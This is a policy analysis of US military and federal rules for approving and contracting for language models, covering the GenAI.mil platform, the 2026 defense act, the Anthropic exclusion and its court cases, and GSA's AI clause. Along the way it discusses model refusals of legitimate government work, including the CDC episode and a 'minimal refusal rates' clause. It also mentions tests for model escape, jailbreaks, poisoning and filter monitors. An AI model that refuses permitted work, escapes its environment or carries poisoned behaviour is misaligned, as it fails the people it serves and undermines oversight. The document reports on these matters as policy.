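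The search for ways out of the model's environment is an important test of its behavior, because a model that escaped could do far more damage than one that made a mistake on a travel form. But the test covers only one kind of dangerous action, and a model that passed it could still get a drug dose wrong.

An article on the website of JTNC, a military networking center, noted that the February announcement about ChatGPT did not address data leaks or factual errors. By August, OpenAI had partly addressed the concern about leaks, saying that data on GenAI.mil stay isolated in the government environment and do not train its public or commercial models (Military Times, 2026). On factual errors, eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that Level 5 accreditation covers the environment and the information, and does not show which model is more accurate.

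The models also change. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work was already promising a newer version, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). One update can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that when xAI won its Pentagon award in July 2025, a recent update had led the public Grok chatbot to make racist and antisemitic comments. This is not evidence about the version of Grok on GenAI.mil a year later.

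Pentagon and OpenAI officials say they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and the department tests combat tools separately. The Navy, which requires its users to use GenAI.mil as their chatbot platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI), also bars them from entering protected health information, so a naval hospital could not use it to summarize patient records. These limits considerably reduce the possible harm, as long as people follow them.

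Even so, mistakes in paperwork can endanger people. In the first weeks, some service members wondered whether to use the chatbot for risk assessments at a rifle range or weather analyses for drone flights. They told DefenseScoop that they had received little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data, though the department had announced free training. An infantry corporal who had used the chatbot to help write standard procedures praised it for covering things he hadn't considered, but warned that users must check everything it writes.

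### AI security in the 2026 defense act

Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address threats such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its trained refusals) and poisoned training data. It therefore covers some bad behavior, but only when an attacker or a disobedient user provokes it.

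U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is meant to put security requirements into vendors' contracts. The Secretary first develops a framework to protect against theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The department then amends its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or takes "other similar action", to require vendors to follow the framework. This applies to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a "contract or other agreement". That wording seems broad enough to include other transaction (OT) agreements, though the department would probably have to write the terms into each one.

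The section would also require a vendor to prevent the theft of software for evaluating whether a model is trustworthy, but it would not require the vendor to run that software.

The requirements will take time to reach contracts. The act sets no deadline for them and required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). They are also supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's program for checking how contractors protect sensitive information. In July 2026 the department suspended that program's second phase, keeping contractors' self-assessments but dropping the planned requirement for outside certification (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). A task force had outlined reforms by October (Federal News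 Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). If the AI requirements followed the reduced program, the Pentagon would largely depend on vendors' own attestations.

Section 1533 deals more with behavior. It creates a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard assessment for AI models. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires this assessment to include performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team has until June 1, 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, among other criteria. GenAI.mil has had more than 1.7 million users, but a single hospital's assistant could fall below the threshold.

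By the 2028 deadline, Gemini will have been on GenAI.mil for two years. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the department may implement the framework with less attention to safety than the text suggests, because its leaders have prioritized faster adoption. The framework could still become the first department-wide test of what these models write, but that depends on standards the team has not finished.

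### Who decides, and on what evidence

| Gate | Who decides | Main evidence | Does it examine the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional cloud authorization | DISA | FedRAMP assessment, Pentagon cloud security requirements | Generally not; for GenAI.mil, the NSA also looks for ways the model might escape |
| ATO | Authorizing official | Security plan, assessment of controls, open weaknesses, any test results | Only if the test results cover it |
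| Continuous ATO | Authorizing official; a watch officer can disconnect the system | Live monitoring data | Only if the data include a measure of it |
| Developmental testing | Component, working with the contractor | Tests against the contract's technical requirements | Yes, for behavior named in the contract |
| Operational testing | Component; the operational test director oversees designated programs | Use in realistic conditions | Yes, where it affects the mission |
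| Benchmarks under the September 2026 instruction | Component | Benchmarks that the component defines | Yes, if the component chooses such benchmarks |
| Security requirements under section 1513 (in development) | Secretary of Defense sets them | Not yet settled | No, apart from the effects of tampering |
| Assessment under section 1533 (due by 2028) | Secretary of Defense, using the CDAO-led team's framework | Performance standards and tests | Yes, for major systems |

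### The case for faster approval

The department argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In its view, the old checklists left systems vulnerable to sophisticated enemies because officials spent their time on documents while threats changed. Delay also keeps useful tools from the people who need them. When ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, an official told DefenseScoop that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to field capabilities faster than adversaries could adapt. By the same argument, soldiers may die while a tool that would help their unit notice an attack sooner awaits approval.

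Congress accepts part of this. Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services, and section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits. The Pentagon can also point to gains from tools already in use. It told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The time saved is impressive, but these figures don't measure the quality of the order.

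The argument is strongest against duplicated security reviews and stale paperwork, and continuous monitoring and reusing evidence are sensible ways to address both. It is a much weaker reason to skip tests of behavior. The steps that officials have described in ChatGPT's long approval mostly involved building and securing an environment. A hospital could run its thousand test records while DISA did that work and lose hardly any time.

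## Can a military contract remove safeguards?

The Pentagon's contracts can remove safeguards from a language model, although its security reviews mostly add them. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered that every contract for AI services allow the military any lawful use of the product, regardless of the vendor's policy. Anthropic refused to give up two of its restrictions, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

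A contract amendment can delete a usage restriction, but removing a trained refusal requires changing the model. The Pentagon openly demanded an end to usage restrictions. Contract documents made public in September 2026 indicate that it also asked OpenAI for a model that refuses less.

### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025, the department signed its prototype OT agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, a news organization, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models.

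The forecasts might help the department prepare, since the developers know their models best. But a forecast does not oblige anyone to change a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies reporting the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

Anthropic had already relaxed its safeguards for military customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, the commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.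 The military's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

A developer can have good reasons to relax a safeguard for a particular buyer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A disease agency may well need to ask questions about dangerous pathogens that would look suspicious coming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

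The court called the two remaining prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

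### The January memo and the two refused uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. Officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy with a memo on AI strategy, which gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

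The memo also told officials to use models without "usage policy constraints" that might interfere with lawful military uses. Tillipman, the procurement-law scholar, reads the instruction as covering filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms, since filters and refusals can also block lawful uses. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to act as people intend.

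Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei defended the prohibition on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the one on surveillance partly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an analyst might lawfully hold millions of separate records, which a model could combine into a profile of every person mentioned in them. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

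The parties could in principle have settled the objection about autonomous weapons by agreeing on a maximum error rate that a model must meet in testing before the military uses it in such weapons. The objection about surveillance would need a different solution, because testing cannot determine how much surveillance the law ought to allow.

### The case for unrestricted use

The Pentagon's main argument is about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the American people. It adds that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

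The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already limit what government officials may do, whatever their contracts say. Voters can also punish leaders who abuse their powers, but they can't do the same to a company's executives. Private restrictions could also vary by vendor, so two units doing the same lawful job might work under different rules because they bought different models.

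Reliability is the more practical concern. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If drones were approaching a base and the crew had to reach a company executive before using its defenses, the delay could kill people. A refusal trained into the model could be worse, because there might be nobody to call and users often can't predict when a model will refuse.

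This concern is a strong reason to remove unpredictable refusals from a defensive system. It is a weaker objection to a written prohibition with no technical enforcement, which cannot disable anything during an attack. Such a prohibition could still make a commander hesitate or lead to a dispute with the vendor during an operation.

Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It presented its two limits as warnings from a manufacturer that knew its product's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch vendors. The department was free to accept, and Anthropic does not dispute its right to choose its suppliers. The lawsuits concern the further steps the department took.

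### From an ultimatum to an exclusion

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would label it a danger to national security. Or he might treat its services as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide them without the restrictions.

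Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to ban all business with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on March 3. Michael had given the reasoning for it in a four-page memo the day before. He argued that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" and warned that it could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

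The technical evidence did not support the warning about live interference. Anthropic showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and the government did not contradict this. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before it is used, without Anthropic's supervision. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. This is a real worry because tests could miss a well-hidden change, but many other defense vendors could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

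The department's conduct before and after the designation also suggests that it had little fear of sabotage. While the restrictions were in force, it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

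### OpenAI's agreement and its March amendments

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". According to Tillipman, the published terms allowed any lawful use and dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies.

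Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users began a boycott. On March 2, Altman published amendments. One bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

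Tillipman doubts that the amendment adds much. The reference to applicable laws could allow the government to conduct any surveillance it considers lawful. The word "intentionally" also limits the prohibition. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result includes details about fifty Americans, the prohibition might not apply because the analyst did not set out to monitor them. It would apply if the contract defines domestic surveillance to include information collected incidentally, but OpenAI has not published enough of the contract to show whether it does.

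OpenAI describes its limits more firmly. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits largely match Anthropic's two prohibitions and add a third. The released amendment of February 27 also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the oversight is. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified work.

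In May the department announced deals with a larger group of companies for its classified networks. DW listed seven and noted that Anthropic was missing. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle and quoted the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). Vendors may therefore still have room to negotiate some limits under the new policy.

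### Three ways to hold a limit

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits and accepted OpenAI's, although both companies wanted to prevent similar uses. Tillipman attributes this mainly to who has the power to interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's agreement refers to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI also relies on technical controls, such as filters it runs itself.

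| How the contract holds the limit | Who interprets it in practice | What can stop a forbidden use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prohibition | Vendor and government, from the contract's wording | The vendor objects or withdraws the model | The vendor may not see the use, and remedies come late |
| Reference to existing law | The government, at least at first | Government lawyers and overseers, or later a court | The government's interpretation can change |
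| Technical controls the vendor keeps | The vendor, when it sets up its filters | A filter blocks the request | The government may insist that the vendor loosen them |

If an official wanted a model to search Americans' messages for signs of political unrest, and a department lawyer considered this lawful, an explicit ban on mass surveillance would still forbid it. But the vendor might learn of the search only from a newspaper, and by then it could do little. A contractor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation typically has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Under an OT agreement, it has whatever procedure the parties wrote down. It could end the contract, but only after the search had happened. Even then, the government might keep using the model, since the Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had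 a replacement.

If the contract only refers to existing law, the lawyer's opinion is enough for the search to go ahead, though a court might disagree months or years later. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which could stop the department from widening its permissions by rewriting its own policy on autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how this would work without the full text.

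A filter could block the search when the official tries it. Tillipman considers OpenAI's technical controls perhaps the most meaningful protection available on paper, but she questions whether they would survive a conflict with the buyer. If a filter blocks something that "any lawful use" permits, the January memo suggests that the department would expect OpenAI to lift the block. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

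Amodei was harsher, reportedly calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had cut off his own company, so his opinion alone is weak evidence. Testing the filters on realistic military requests would provide much stronger evidence.

Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because procurement was never designed to. She agrees that public law already applies, as defenders of the Pentagon can argue, but she objects that officials and vendors now work out in private how old laws apply to new capabilities. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's prohibitions, which the public had no part in writing. They also bound only the users of one company's model, so the department could escape them by changing vendors.

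### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The released papers also show an attempt to change the model itself. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, labeled P00003, contained a request for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same label.

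OpenAI and the Pentagon deny ever agreeing to the clause. Evans said the department had proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

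The denials are specific, and an agency can easily release the wrong file. But the lawyer's first answer and the matching label are reasons to doubt them, and only the final text of P00003 could settle the matter. OpenAI's own account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. That request fits Tillipman's view that the January memo treats refusals as constraints to remove.

A tester could easily check such a clause by sending the model a thousand typical military requests and counting the refusals, but the count would not show which refusals were mistakes. If the model refused 45 routine questions about explosives disposal and five orders to help conceal the killing of prisoners, a vendor could reach a perfect score by removing all 50 refusals, including the five that military law would require a soldier to make. A better clause would set a low limit on refusals of approved tasks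 and require a separate test of how the model handles clearly unlawful ones. The document is heavily redacted, so the department may have defined the rate more carefully than the visible text suggests.

Soldiers need models that answer legitimate questions, and a general-purpose chatbot may refuse many of these, so a lower refusal rate could be an improvement. But a contract that measures only the refusal rate gives the vendor no reason to keep the refusals that protect people.

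### Two courts and two statutes

The department had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. One law, section 3252 of the military code, lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She held that the law covers hidden attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found serious procedural faults. Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not be enough, although the department could have stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence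 under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin also concluded that the government had acted unconstitutionally. In her view, it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government's views, and it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She reasoned that the restrictions could not explain the punishment, because the government had not reacted this way in the two years they had been in force.

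The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The majority held that the department had good grounds to doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

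The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this too requires ill intent, but the majority disagreed. As quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority defined "manipulate" as to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". It considered what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case and opposes the ruling.

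Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition would make any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes differ. A company might fall under a law about "any person" without falling under one about "an adversary". The courts' accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was retaliating for public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the government considered essential. The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. Lin described the CDC episode as a problem Anthropic had promptly fixed, while the majority treated refusals of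 government requests as evidence of a continuing risk.

The majority has a good practical point, since a crew whose system fails during an attack is in the same danger whatever the vendor's motive. At the oral argument, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But a buyer can usually choose another product if one is unsuitable. The disagreement is largely about whether Congress meant this law for unreliable products as well as treacherous suppliers.

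The majority's definition could also affect safeguards that no contract mentions. If declining to allow something counts as denying it, a trained refusal is a denial about as much as a hidden off switch is. Defense vendors would then have a reason to remove refusals before anyone asks. The Secretary must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. A vendor that explains its model's refusals in advance and agrees on them with the buyer would probably face less risk than Anthropic did, but it would still depend on the department's consent.

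### The rehearing petition

The exclusion already affects other companies' products. In April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it during the case, MeriTalk reported that the label stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might drop them to avoid separating its military and civilian work, and would then lose whatever safeguards Claude had in both.

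On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Anthropic also said in the petition that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The statute allows delayed notice for urgent security reasons, and the majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

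Legal commentators have given Anthropic some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress had different threats in mind from those the majority identified using a dictionary. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse treated the petition as undecided on November 20.

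## What do US government-wide AI clauses make vendors do?

The Pentagon negotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI separately, but other rules now apply to federal purchases of language models in general. The White House sets conditions for almost every model an agency buys, and GSA has written a clause for its shared contracts. These rules reach military and Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals but don't bind private ones.

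Unlike FedRAMP, these rules directly address what a model writes. They mostly require paperwork from vendors, but a few duties require a test or new engineering.

### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The White House budget director turned them into purchasing rules that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo known as M-26-04, told agencies to put both into their contracts:

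- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be nonpartisan. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's purpose was political, and its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, but its truth-seeking requirement also applies far beyond politics. If the military hospital's assistant states a drug dose that isn't in the patient's record, it has answered untruthfully when it should have acknowledged that the record was incomplete. The hospital can therefore cite a government-wide rule against the mistake it worries about most. But the rule sets no maximum error rate, and no current model is truthful every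 time.

A vendor may be able to meet the neutrality principle through disclosure alone. For example, the exception for visible judgments seems to apply if the vendor's standing instructions to the model favor one side of a dispute over vaccine mandates and users can easily read those instructions.

M-26-04 covers the military departments but exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to those systems too where feasible. An assistant that summarizes patient records would probably not be exempt. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

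### What a vendor must hand over

Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
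- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already write most of these documents for their commercial customers, so an established vendor could comply by sending existing files and providing a general email address for the reports. The benchmark scores on a model card are evidence about the model's behavior, but the developer chose the benchmarks, and they may have little to do with drug doses.

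An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It might ask what kinds of answers the vendor's filters block, how the model did on bias tests, or how accurate it is on ambiguous questions. It might also ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask which filters or further training the vendor added. The hospital would probably benefit most from a feature that makes the model cite its sources, since a doctor could then check a dose against the record in seconds. A vendor without that feature would have to build it, and a vendor that had never measured accuracy on ambiguous questions would have to test it.

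Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to an existing contract only where practicable, at the latest before they extend it. The criticism fits the four mandatory items well. The memo does require agencies to obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies and to give their staff a way to report violations. Agencies should also make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. However, they can do this only after someone finds a violation, and M-26-04 does not require agencies to run their own tests.

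### The Pentagon's October templates

Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Pentagon issued templates for its own buyers on October 20. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, they came with a memo from John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, and there are three of them:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects the transparency requirements
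- language for the solicitation, which tells vendors what documents to provide
- contract language for the statement of work, which describes what the vendor must deliver.

Tenaglia reminded buyers that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but he let each part of the department adapt the wording to its purchase and the risk. At the military hospital, the vendor's work would depend largely on how the clinical and computing staff filled in the memorandum. The vendor could answer a minimal request with existing files, but it would have to measure performance if the staff also asked for accuracy scores and wrote a dose test into the statement of work.

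The templates give busy contracting officers existing wording to use, which makes them more likely to include the principles in a contract. But as Harper describes them, the templates mainly concern the documents that vendors submit.

### GSA's draft ban on refusals

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on March 6, would have given agencies a license to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the wording that Anthropic refused to accept from the Pentagon. The license would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce an answer "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies".

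GSA added that this did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interpreted the ban as limiting filters and other guardrails that run while the model answers and go beyond what the law requires. For example, if a vendor's filter blocked a VA researcher's question about how a dangerous bacterium spreads, the vendor would have had to lift the block. If the model had instead learned to refuse such questions, the vendor could have left it unchanged. The draft therefore gave vendors some reason to train the limits they wanted to keep into the model, where buyers would find them hardest to adjust.

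The final clause probably does not include the ban, though the evidence is indirect. GSA published a second draft on June 17, after strong objections from industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose, which had contained the ban. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes in the final clause in some detail without mentioning refusals. The article may have omitted the ban, so a vendor with its own filters should check the license terms in GSA's published memo. The final clause does require vendors to report weakened guardrails, but the March draft contained both that duty and the ban, so the duty doesn't show whether the ban remains.

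### The clause in force since October 19

The final version took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. It applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or an office tool in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only internally.

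Will quotes many of the clause's terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post recommending parts of the clause to private buyers, explains the testing terms in more detail. The table draws on both and on Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Duty | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model for accuracy | Documents that describe the efforts, though test results would be better evidence |
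| Make best efforts to let the government run automated assessments of the system in use | New engineering, unless a suitable interface exists |
| Let the government suspend use at any time | No preparation |
| Report, within seven days of identifying it, a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful | A written notice, but the vendor needs a test to know whether one is due |
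| Make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions) | Engineering to run both at once |
| Summarize the steps that an AI agent recorded, including the sources it retrieved | New engineering where the feature is missing, with a temporary substitute allowed |
| Pass the clause to certain subcontractors and make best efforts to vet them | Documents |
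| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | A written notice |
| Delete government data and custom models when the contract ends | Engineering, plus a written record of the deletion |
| Pay decommissioning costs after termination for cause, up to 25% of the affected order | Money |

The accuracy duty replaced most of the March draft's language on unbiased AI. It keeps the idea that a model should acknowledge uncertainty, which suits the hospital's dose rule. But it only requires the vendor to make an effort. If the assistant invents a dose, the vendor may still have met the duty by training the model carefully and testing it on thousands of questions. The duty fits resellers less well, because they can configure a model but usually cannot design or train one.

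The right to run assessments is more promising. The government can use its own benchmarks to test the version its users have for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The hospital could run its thousand prepared records through the assistant every month without waiting for the vendor's figures. Under the March draft, the government did not have to show vendors its benchmarks, which would have made it harder to train a model to pass them. It would also have made it hard for a vendor that failed to dispute the result or fix the cause.

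But the government does not have to use this right. A hospital gains little from a testing interface if it has no prepared records and nobody to judge the answers. The vendor could build the interface and no assessment might ever take place.

Both earlier drafts allowed the government to suspend a system until the vendor had fixed its performance problems. The final wording has no such limit. If doctors found several invented doses in one morning, the hospital could stop using the assistant that afternoon and investigate later. An agency could also suspend a model for a poor reason, and a vendor might change its product to avoid that.

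The payment after termination is for decommissioning, or taking the system out of service, and does not compensate patients for injuries. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000. The March draft made vendors liable for "reasonable" costs with no maximum. A cap makes the risk easier for a small company to bear, but an agency that relies on a system for its daily work could spend more than a quarter of the order's value on replacing it.

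### Subcontractors and the company that trained the model

GSA's June draft would have applied the clause to the whole supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists developers, operators, integrators and service providers among those affected, even if they had not signed the main contract. The final clause applies to such companies only if they handle government data.

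That limit makes sense for privacy, since there is little point in requiring a company to delete patient records it never receives. It makes less sense for duties about how a model behaves. For example, a developer might license a model to an integrator, which runs it on its own servers for the VA. The developer never handles the VA's data, so it may well fall outside the clause, even though it decided how the model was trained and knows most about why the model refuses requests or invents things. The integrator is then responsible for a model whose training it did not control.

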